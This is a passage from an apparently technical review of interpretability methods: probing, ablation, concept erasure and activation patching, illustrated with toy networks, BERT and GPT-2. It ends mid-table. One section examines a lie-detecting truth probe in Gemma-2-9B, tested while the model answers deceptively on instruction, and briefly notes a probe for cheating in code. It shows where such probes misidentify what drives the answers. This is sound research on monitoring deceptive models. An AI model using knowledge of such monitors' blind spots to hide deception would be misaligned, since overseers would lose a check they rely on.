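Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on artificial pictures in which they controlled shape, texture and colour separately. Linear probes could decode all three cues from the upper layers of untrained networks, and decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of one such network. Training a network to classify by one cue made the other two less decodable, but probes still decoded them with above-chance accuracy.

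When two cues predicted the label equally well, one always became much more decodable than the other. Colour became more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture, the same order as before training. In some layers the less decodable cue was even harder to decode than in the untrained network. Decodability may therefore help predict which cue a network will come to favour, but Hermann and Lampinen measured only what the layers represented, not how much each cue affected the answer.

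The cue that a probe decodes best is not always the one the network relies on most. Hermann and Lampinen cite an earlier finding that shape was more decodable than texture in the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet. Yet Geirhos and colleagues had found that such networks mostly follow texture when the two cues conflict.

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) instead estimated how many of a layer's units encode shape and how many encode texture. They used style transfer to make pairs of pictures that shared only a shape, such as one photograph repainted with two textures, and pairs that shared only a texture. A unit that encodes shape should respond similarly to both pictures in a shape pair, so they correlated each unit's responses across the pairs and converted the totals for each cue into an estimated number of units. In the last stage of a ResNet-50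 trained on ImageNet, they estimated that 349 of the 2,048 units encoded shape and 692 encoded texture. For the same architecture trained on repainted pictures, the estimates were 536 for shape and 477 for texture. The ImageNet-trained network, which follows texture, thus also encodes shape, though in fewer units.

These figures are also relevant to Kayyam's claim that retraining on repainted pictures changes a network's behaviour but not its mechanism. Ordinary training and training on repainted pictures assigned almost the same share of units to shape in the first three of five stages, but in the last stage the share was 17.0% after ordinary training and 26.2% after training on repainted pictures. So the retraining changed what the late layers represent. It may still have left early processing unchanged, which would make Kayyam partly right.

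The estimates are better for comparing networks than for counting shape units. Islam and colleagues also tested networks that see only small patches, at most 9 pixels across in the extreme case, and so cannot detect an object's outline. The method still assigned 276 units to shape. In another test, they froze each network and trained a small read-out module to draw the object's silhouette from the activations. A network trained on repainted pictures could classify a bird correctly by shape even though the module recovered only part of its outline. This is further reason not to assume that a network that classifies by shape encodes the whole shape.

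### A network that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied probing and activation patching to a vision transformer that counts objects. The network divides a picture into patches and represents each one as a list of activations, called a token. An additional token, CLS, gathers information from the others and supplies the final answer. Huang and Chang trained the network on artificial pictures with one to ten black squares and rectangles until it counted perfectly. Every patch was either completely black or empty, so they knew which tokens belonged to objects.

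At each of the 12 layers, they trained linear probes to read the total count from a random object token, a random background token and the CLS token. For patching, they paired a picture of objects A and B with a copy that lacked B. They then copied a token from one run into the same layer of the other and recorded whether the answer changed between 1 and 2.

| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of copying the token |
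|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | Middle | Weak, but rising | Answer changes to the other picture's count |
| Object A | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Final | High | Answer changes to the other picture's count |

The effect of object A in the middle layers is surprising, because A is in both pictures. Copying its token from the two-object run into the one-object run does not add an object, yet it changes the answer from 1 to 2. The reverse copy changes the answer from 2 to 1. The token must therefore carry some information about the rest of the picture. This information is imprecise. In a test with four objects, copying the token of the only object present in both pictures raised the answer from 1 only to 2. Huang and Chang tried 20 pairs of pictures and found the same general pattern.

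Huang and Chang suggest a preliminary explanation based on attention, the operation by which tokens take information from one another. In the middle layers, attention may be reading from the object tokens, so changing them affects the answer. It may also still be writing to the CLS token, so later layers overwrite whatever a researcher inserts there. By the final layers, the answer in the CLS token is fixed, and the token no longer takes important information from the object tokens.

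The result for the final object tokens is more secure than the result for weakly decodable tokens, and the architecture partly guarantees it. After the last layer, only the CLS token feeds the answer, so an object token cannot affect the answer there, whatever it contains. The result for weakly decodable tokens is less certain because the probes had to choose among ten counts and were trained on only about 750 pictures, while each token contains 768 numbers. The patch only had to change whether the model favored 1 or 2. A probe trained to distinguish just those two counts might have done considerably better in the middle layers.

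### A truth probe taken apart

A similar question arises for probes meant to detect lies. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. Under an instruction to answer deceptively, the model reads a factual statement and answers "True" or "False". The probe, a single direction in the activations of layer 20, separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

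To find which parts of this direction affect the answer, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates activations as a sum of a few features from a large set, here 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features, though chance would have produced only about two.

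They then ablated sets of features by subtracting their contribution from the activations, and counted how many answers flipped.

| Features ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output much more than removing the shared ones did, but it changed the model's answers less. A researcher who looked only at the probe's output would therefore have misidentified which features mattered more to the model's answers.

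The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, probe-only features flipped 8.5%, and random features still flipped 1%. Shared features still had the largest effect, but probe-only features clearly affected the answers too.

Removing the probe's entire direction did affect behaviour, flipping 18.1% of answers. Removing 16 features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and how strongly they activate flipped 17.6%, compared with 12.1% for 16 shared features. The result is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. The probe found a direction that affects the answer, but its weights alone were a poor guide to which features within that direction mattered.

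In a sample of 800 statements, the flips lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%, so they did not make the model more honest either. The model changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is partly because it had originally answered "True" 710 times, but the rates also differ, with about 12% of the "True" answers changing and 4% of the "False" ones. The shared features seem to push the model towards "True" whether or not a statement is true. These results come from one model, one layer and one task. When Tiwari and colleagues tried the method on a probe for cheating in computer code, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, so ablating the autoencoder's features could not show what the probe depended on.

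The gap between decoding and causal effect varies widely across other models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied relations such as Tokyo being part of Japan. They found directions that let them decode the larger category, then tested whether pushing activations along those directions changed the model's answer. For categories of organisms, Llama 3.2 3B scored 90% on decoding and 65% on the interventions, while Qwen3 14B scored 80% and 12%. Decoding accuracy fell below 2% when the researchers shuffled the category labels, so the original accuracy was not due to chance. Qwen's low intervention score doesn't prove that it ignores the information, because it may use it through some other direction.

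### Why unused information persists

Training changes a network's weights to improve its answers, and removing a harmless cue may not improve them. A cue can therefore remain encoded because no later computation uses it, like the colour in h3.

A network can also encode a cue it doesn't use because the cue comes with information it does need. For example, a network that compares sentences has to represent which words they contain, and a representation of the word "walked" can also reveal its tense. For this reason, Ravichander and colleagues warn that a probe detects only *some* property correlated with the one of interest, and can't identify which.

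In other cases the network has already used the information. The count in Huang and Chang's final object tokens is probably left over from a computation whose result has moved to the CLS token. Yoshida and colleagues similarly found that a vision-language model's later image layers held the number of shapes or arrows at almost every patch, including empty background, and suggested that these patches may store or collect information about the whole picture. Patching earlier layers can help separate leftover information from information that was never used, because changing a cue at the stage where the network uses it should change the answer.

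Sometimes a network encodes a helpful cue but does not use it. Yoshida and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL, the main model they tested, correctly identified which way an arrow pointed only 53.9% of the time (chance was 50%), although probes could decode the direction from its activations. They counted any probe that beat chance as successful, so the signal may have been weak. Still, the model seems to have failed partly because it did not use the direction it had encoded.

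### Cues that a linear probe misses

The opposite error is to conclude from a failed probe that a cue is absent or unused. Suppose two hidden units, u and v, are each +1 or −1 at random, and the cue is their product, so it is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. No linear classifier can get more than three of the four combinations right, and standard logistic regression, fitted to all four equally, does no better than chance. But a later layer can compute whether u and v match, and the network's answer may depend only on that. Hermann and Lampinen used this kind of cue as a difficult feature in their experiments.

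Real networks also seem to contain information that linear probes can't extract. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for grammatical dependencies between words, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.9%, while a simpler probe with no hidden layers scored 89.0%. They concluded that some information about grammar was not available to the simpler probe. Part of the difference may be due to memorising, but a gap remained after they tuned both probes for selectivity.

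Information can also be spread over several sites. In Yoshida and colleagues' experiments with diagrams, probes on individual image patches could barely decode the properties of an arrow. For most properties, accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that named the two shapes the arrow joined. The information at those words could only have come from the image tokens, so the image tokens must have held it in some form that the patch probes missed.

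Researchers can check for such misses with a nonlinear probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for networks that process sequences. Where a linear probe had done poorly, a probe with a hidden layer found nothing extra. However, a stronger probe is also better at working out cues that the network itself never computes. A nonlinear probe also does not help with timing. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes that information may influence the output before it becomes easy to decode linearly, as Huang and Chang's middle-layer tokens appear to do.

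### Why a decoder's features need not be causes

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with brain recordings. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) starts from a simple causal order in which a stimulus affects brain activity, which affects a response. A *decoding model* predicts the stimulus or response from the recorded activity, as a probe does. An *encoding model* predicts the activity at each place from the stimulus or response. The rules state what each model implies about causes, and Weichwald and colleagues intend them to apply beyond brains to any such models trained on experimental data.

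A feature X_i is relevant to decoding C if it improves the prediction of C when all the other features are known, that is, if C and X_i are dependent given the remaining features. Relevance in this sense is about information, and it neither implies causation nor follows from it.

A feature can help a linear probe decode a cue even if the feature is unrelated to the stimulus. Let one unit be a = c + n, where c is the cue and n is unrelated noise, and let another be b = n. The best linear probe computes a − b, which equals c exactly. It gives b as much weight as a, although b contains no information about the cue, because subtracting b cancels the noise in a.

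A feature that helps a probe predict the network's answer need not cause that answer. Weichwald, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging*, describe a case in which an unrecorded variable affects two recorded features and the response. Both features help to predict the response, but changing either would not affect it. Huang and Chang's final object tokens fit this pattern well. Earlier activations determine both the count encoded in those tokens and the network's answer, so the tokens predict the answer without affecting it.

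A feature can also be irrelevant to the decoder and still be a cause of the response. If X₂ affects the response only through X₁, then X₂ adds no information about the response once X₁ is known. A decoder can therefore leave X₂ out, even though changing X₂ would still change the response. Weichwald and colleagues conclude that a decoding model alone can't settle whether a feature is a cause, whether the feature is relevant or irrelevant to the decoder.

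Encoding models allow some firmer conclusions. If an experimenter sets the stimulus at random and a feature varies with it, the stimulus must affect the feature. In a network, this shows that a cue reaches a site, but not that it goes any further. If we assume that independence in the data always reflects the causal structure (an assumption called faithfulness), then a feature that is statistically unrelated to the response does not cause it. The network that checks whether u and v match violates this assumption, because u alone is statistically unrelated to the answer, yet flipping u on any input flips the answer.

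Brain researchers often have to accept uncertainty about whether the brain uses the information they decode, because they can record activity more easily than they can change it. In an artificial network, a researcher can test this directly by removing the decoded information and measuring the effect on the network's answers, as in amnesic probing.

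## Removing a cue from the network's activations

Amnesic probing removes a cue from a network's activations at one site. If this changes the output more than a comparable removal of something else does, the network was probably using the removed information at that site. The inference is less reliable if the removal takes away too much or too little, or leaves the later layers with activations they can't process normally.

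### Choosing a replacement value

The three forms of ablation are named after the value that replaces the unit's own: *zero*, *mean* and *resample* ablation, the last of which takes the value from a randomly chosen input. In the toy network, zero and the mean are the same, because h2 is +1 as often as −1. Suppose instead that the colour unit computes h2 = 5 + c and the output subtracts the constant again:

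z = 2h1 + h2 − 5.

The score z is still 2s + c. With both cues at +1, mean ablation sets h2 to 5 and lowers z from 3 to 2, as removing colour should. Resampling h2 from another input gives a z of 3 or 1, depending on that input's colour, and the average is 2. Zero ablation removes the constant 5 as well as the colour, so z falls to −3 and the answer flips.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. Let *a* be the unit's value on the input, *a′* its value on a matched input with the opposite cue, and *m* the midpoint between them. Replacing the unit's value with *v* then gives a dose of

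λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′).

A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the cue, and −1 replaces it with the opposite cue. In the example, mean ablation has a dose of 0 and resampling has a dose of +1 or −1, but zero ablation has a dose of −5, which is far outside the unit's normal range. In the language models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the dose of a zero or mean ablation varied from prompt to prompt, so the same ablation may remove a signal on one prompt and reverse it on another.

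### Erasing a direction

A network may spread a cue over many units that also carry other information. Concept erasure therefore edits directions instead of units. The basic step removes a direction w from the activations h:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

Here w·h is the sum of the products of the matching entries of w and h. After the removal, w·h′ = 0, so a probe with weights w gives every input the same score. Tiwari and colleagues removed Gemma's truth direction in this way. In the toy network, removing w = (0, 1, 0) sets h2 to 0, but a new probe can still detect colour from h3.

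*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) removes such leftovers over several rounds. In each round, it trains a linear classifier to predict the cue from what remains of the activations, then removes the classifier's directions. It stops when no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. Each round can remove one direction per class, so erasing a property with 40 classes may remove hundreds of directions.

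*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a single formula. It rests on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the activations have the same average for every class of the cue. (The theorem measures performance by the usual training losses.) The formula makes these averages equal:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the directions in which the rescaled activations vary with the cue, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all the edits that remove the cue by multiplying the activations by a matrix and adding a constant, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that, for a two-valued cue, LEACE reduces to removing one steering direction if the activations have mean zero and their components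 are uncorrelated with equal variance.

### Amnesic probing of BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They used INLP to erase six linguistic properties from its last layer, then counted how many words BERT still predicted correctly. The properties were each word's dependency label (its grammatical relation to another word), its coarse part of speech, its fine-grained part of speech, whether it belonged to a name, whether it began a phrase, and whether it ended one.

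One control removed the same number of random directions. The other, called a selectivity control, restored the erased property by attaching its correct value to the activations and retraining the final prediction step. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the drop. In the experiment below, BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

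| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | After random removal | With property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% | 74% |
| Fine part of speech | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% | 93% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Name | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% | 96% |
| Phrase start | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% | 97% |
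| Phrase end | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% | 97% |

Probes could decode phrase boundaries well, compared with about 59% accuracy from always guessing the more common class, yet erasing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only about 0.09, but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The phrase-boundary result is therefore better evidence that BERT can encode a property without using it at the site where it was erased.

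Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. For coarse part of speech, probes scored above 80% at every layer when BERT could see the words, but erasing this information did the most harm at layer 11 of 12.

The effect also depended on the type of word being predicted. When the researchers hid that word, erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Part of speech narrows the candidates more for determiners, because there are few determiners and thousands of nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final" after the erasure.

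### Erasing too much

The large fall in accuracy for dependency labels is only weak evidence that BERT relies on them, because INLP removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations, and removing as many random directions reduced accuracy almost as much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties with erasers that remove fewer directions. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly. Each random removal deletes as many directions as the eraser to its left.

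| Property erased | INLP | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, INLP hurt BERT's performance less than random removal did, so its results gave no evidence that BERT used them. LEACE did more damage than random removal every time, as did mean projection, a simpler method that removes one direction per class based on the class averages. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the drops in performance under INLP suggested.

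The choice of erasure method can also change the layer at which a cue seems to matter most. In the replication in *LEACE*, INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest gap between real and random removal at layer 11, so their control had apparently corrected for much of INLP's excess damage.

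Even a method that changes the activations as little as possible will remove other information the network uses if that information is correlated with the cue. Take a network with h1 = s, h2 = c and z = 2h1, which ignores colour entirely. Suppose each cue is +1 on half the inputs used to fit LEACE and the two cues agree on 90% of those inputs, so their correlation is 0.8. LEACE must remove everything that varies linearly with colour, so it sets h2 to 0 and changes h1 to s − 0.8c. The score becomes 2s − 1.6c. When both cues are +1, it falls from 2 to 0.4, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had relied on colour.

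Neither of Elazar and colleagues' controls would reliably detect this mistake. A random direction in a large network usually matters much less than the shape direction, so removing it would do less damage. Giving colour back would restore the score, because the retrained final step could add 0.8c to h1 and recover shape exactly. The remedy is to fit the eraser on inputs where the two cues vary independently, so that their correlation is zero and LEACE leaves h1 unchanged. This requires the same unusual combinations of cues as a cue-conflict test.

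Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the classifier INLP trains to predict the cue can give weight to features of the main task, even when the cue's own features predict the cue perfectly. It is enough for the main-task features to help with the examples closest to the classifier's boundary.

They tested this on text classifiers that they had trained not to use a chosen cue. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the cue was the presence of negation words such as "never". Erasing the cue should not have changed the classifier's accuracy, but INLP eventually reduced it to chance at every level of correlation between cue and label that they tried except zero. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied heavily on the cue.

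Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task where the cue was sentence length, the classifier became more sensitive to length during the first rounds of erasure. This is the same mixing of cues that turned 2s into 2s − 1.6c. Kumar and colleagues recommend running any eraser on a classifier known not to use the cue. The accuracy lost in that test estimates how much false evidence the method can produce that a classifier relies on the cue.

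### Erasing too little

If the erasure leaves part of the cue behind, the output may stay the same only because the network used that part. LEACE can miss a cue entirely if the network encodes it nonlinearly. In the earlier example, the cue is the product of two units, u and v. Both units average zero whether the product is +1 or −1, so LEACE changes nothing, even if the network's answer depends only on the product. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also uses nonlinear classifiers to test what remains after erasure.

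Later layers may also make an erased cue linearly decodable again. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech at each of BERT's first seven layers, one layer at a time, with the input words visible. Probes on the layers after the erasure still came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of error. *Completeness* is how fully an edit changes the target property, and *selectivity* is how little it changes other properties. The paper estimated both with separate probes, trained on data in which the properties were independent. BERT's task was to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". At the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, on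 scales from 0 to 1. A newer eraser, RLACE, did no better. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activations towards the opposite grammatical number instead of removing it. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

Canby and colleagues think erasure itself is the problem, since every English noun is either singular or plural and no real input produces an "erased" activation. But their measure may exaggerate the failure, because it counts an erasure as complete only if the probe assigns equal probability to singular and plural. A probe that confidently predicted "singular" for every erased activation would give a completeness of 0, although a constant prediction contains no information about the noun. A researcher can train a new nonlinear probe on the erased activations to test whether information remains or the original probe is just unreliable on them.

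### When another copy is enough

A complete and selective ablation can still miss a cue that the network uses. Suppose

z = max(a, b),

where units a and b both copy a cue c that is either 1 or 0. Changing c from 1 to 0 in the input takes z from 1 to 0, so the network relies on c completely. Setting a to 0 leaves z at 1, because b is still 1, and setting b to 0 instead also changes nothing. Ablating both takes z to 0 and restores the full effect. Each single ablation correctly shows that the unit is unnecessary while the other works, but it doesn't show that the cue is.

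In a well-studied task, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads (units that move information between tokens) help write that name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that "Mary" normally leads "John" by 2.57 logits, and that ablating all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

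Trying every combination of heads would take too long, so Gong and colleagues ablated each remaining head twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the three main heads, and ranked the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grew. In the max network, the effect of ablating b grows from 0 to 1 once a is removed. In GPT-2, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. When they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%, so the growth depended on which heads were missing.

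Joint ablation can have the opposite problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that two components may be removable together but not singly. If z = 1 + a − b and both units copy c, then z is always 1 and the network does not rely on c. Ablating both units leaves z at 1, but when c is 1, ablating only a gives 0 and ablating only b gives 2. The paper therefore tests its explanations with random partial ablations and combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

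Concept erasure removes both copies if they are in the same layer, but a later layer may receive a copy by another route. *LEACE* addresses this by erasing the cue at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasures have already changed. Erasing part of speech this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser that makes larger edits raised the loss to 3.24. Guessing from word-piece frequencies alone gives a lower loss, 2.90, so much of the older eraser's extra loss probably came from damage to information other than part of speech.

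### Self-repair and counterweights

Backup heads are one form of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as which sport a player was known for. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit with the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer by resampling. The drop was usually smaller. A later attention layer often contributed more after the ablation, and later layers that normally suppressed the leading answer suppressed it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

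Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing individual attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They measured it by subtracting the change in the head's direct effect from the change in the logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the network did better without the head.

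Some of this repair occurs without a backup. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later one, responding to the first, subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The ablation understates how much the first component adds, but it correctly measures how much the output depends on that component. If x carries a cue, removing the cue from the input would also change the logit by 0.3x. This kind of repair is therefore much less misleading about reliance on a cue than the backup in max(a, b).

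Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair is generally of this kind. They asked four language models whether statements were true and varied the dose at one or two neurons that carried more than half of the models' preference between "True" and "False". Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the dose, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights, which had opposed the signal before any ablation. The researchers selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold for whole models. They also found counterweights among GPT-2's heads for the "Mary" task, which suggests that at least some of its backups were active all along.

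Components often counteract each other in intact networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network.

### Damage from unnatural activations

Ablation can also change the output because no real input would produce the altered activations. One cause is normalisation, which divides a token's activations by their overall size. Removing a component usually reduces that size, so normalisation scales up what remains. For example, if ablation removes 0.5 from the correct answer's logit of 10 and normalisation scales up the rest by 5%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.05 = 9.975, and the component appears to contribute only 0.025. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a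 head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation in their experiments to normalisation, but they measured different components on a single task.

Zero ablation tends to change the overall size of the activations most. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct answer's logit even though the head had been supporting that answer. Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the normalisation factor at its original value. Resampled values are individually realistic, but they may be inconsistent with the rest of the activations.

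A better control removes the information but keeps the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares each ablation in an image network with disturbances of the same size, applied at the same place, that are unrelated to what the ablated block computed. One of these disturbances flips signs at random but keeps the magnitude in every channel. In this network, how much other blocks compensated depended on the content of the missing block, not on the size of the disturbance.

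Random-direction controls in amnesic probing match the targeted removal only in the number of directions removed. Activations usually vary less along a random direction than along one that separates common classes, so removing a random direction often disturbs them less. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiment, the random removals matched to LEACE lowered BERT's performance by less than half a percentage point, so even a small effect from LEACE would exceed the control's. A stricter control would also match the size of the edit.

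## Replacing activations and adding steering vectors

Ablation replaces an activation with another value, and a poor choice of value can distort the result. Activation patching takes the value from the network's run on a second input with a different cue.

### The procedure

1. Choose two inputs that differ only in the cue, and call them the base and the source.
2. Run the network on the source and save its activations at the chosen site.
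3. Run the network on the base. At the site, overwrite the activations with the saved ones, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the output with the outputs of the two unpatched runs.

Researchers usually measure the output by the logit difference D, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. To make results comparable, they divide the change by the change that the whole input would have caused:

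effect = (D_patched − D_base) / (D_source − D_base).

An effect of 0 means the patch left D unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it changed D as much as replacing the entire input. The toy network z = 2s + c has only one score, so z takes the place of D. With both cues at +1 in the base and only the colour changed in the source, z is 3 for the base and 1 for the source. Patching h2 lowers z from 3 to 1, so its effect is 1. In the rewired version, where h2 and h3 each carry half of the colour's influence, patching h2 lowers z only to 2, so its effect is 0.5.

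At some sites, the effect has to be exactly 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove this for patching every token position of one layer at once if the two inputs have the same length, because nothing else that affects the output then differs between the runs. Checking for an effect of 1 is therefore a good test of the code. At a smaller site, the effect can exceed 1, which means that mixing the two runs moves the output further than the source input does. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched only the adjective and the verb of film reviews in Pythia-410m, the effect was about 1.2 at two of the layers.

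Patching can also be done in two directions. *Patching a cue in* inserts activations from an input with the cue into a run on an input without it, which tests whether the site is enough to produce the effect. *Patching a cue out* inserts activations from an input without the cue into a run on an input with it, which tests whether the output depends on the site. The two tests can give opposite results. In the earlier network z = max(a, b), where both units copy a cue c, patching a in when c = 0 raises z from 0 to 1, but patching a out when c = 1 changes nothing. If the network instead computes z = min(a, b), patching a in changes nothing, but patching it out lowers z from 1 to 0. In these networks, patching in only one direction would show either the whole effect or none of it, while patching in both shows whether the units are backups for each other or are both necessary.

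### Predicting the result of a swap

A large effect shows that something at the site matters, but not what it is. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a prediction before the patch. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might implement, matches each of its internal variables to a site, and works out what the algorithm would output if one variable had the value it takes on another input. Replacing the activation at the matching site with the one from that other input should make the network produce the same output. Geiger and colleagues call such a patch an *interchange intervention*.

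Their example is a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it first adds x and y, stores the sum at one site, and then adds z. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). Copying the stored sum from the source run into the base run should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which isn't the correct total for either input. If this prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and a similar one holds for the site that stores z, then the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. This means that swapping a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as swapping its site in the network.

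The same reasoning can show which cue a site holds. Suppose the base in the toy network has s = +1 and c = −1, so its score is 1, and the source has the opposite values and a score of −1. Patching h2 from the source should change the score to 3 if h2 holds colour, −3 if it holds shape, and −1 if it holds the final answer. The patched score is 3, which matches colour. This is a cue-conflict test inside the network. Like one on the input, it works because the rival explanations predict different outputs.

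Large networks rarely match the prediction on every pair of inputs, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the network matches it. Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a difficult set of sentence pairs whose labels come from a known tree-structured algorithm. A BERT model that labelled 88% of the sentence pairs correctly partly followed the algorithm's causal structure, but an older kind of network that labelled 46% correctly showed no sign of doing so.

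### A direction that works through a silent unit

Networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers also patch single directions. If v is a direction of length 1, the patch is

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

Patching along a direction v replaces the base activation's component along v with the source activation's and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. The usual way to find v is *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains v until the patched output matches what the hypothesis predicts. Success then depends partly on the training, which has led to a long dispute.

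Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden units to show what can go wrong. For an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum with weights (0, 2, 1). The network therefore returns x, which reaches the output only through the third unit. The first unit also holds x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is 0 on every input.

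With a base of 1 and a source of 5, we can instead patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve the third unit. The two inputs differ along v only because the first unit differs, but the patch spreads that difference equally over the first two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that v carries x to the output, although the patch works by activating the second unit, which is normally inactive.

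Makelov and colleagues then looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small, on the earlier task of completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The cue was the order of the two names. According to earlier work, some attention heads detect the position of the repeated name, and later heads avoid that position and copy the other name. Patching in the position signal from a sentence that begins "John and Mary" should therefore make the later heads copy from the wrong position, so that the model answers "John". Makelov and colleagues reported the percentage by which the patch reduced Mary's lead over John, which averages about 3.5 logits. Dividing by the effect of the whole input would make no sense here, because the right answer is "Mary" in both sentences.

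They compared two sites. One was the eighth-layer MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token position separately and that the earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In each, they patched the whole site, a direction trained with DAS, and the same direction without the part that later computation ignores. (For the residual stream, this means the part ignored by the three heads that copy the name.)

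| Patched | Fall in Mary's lead | Answers changed to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
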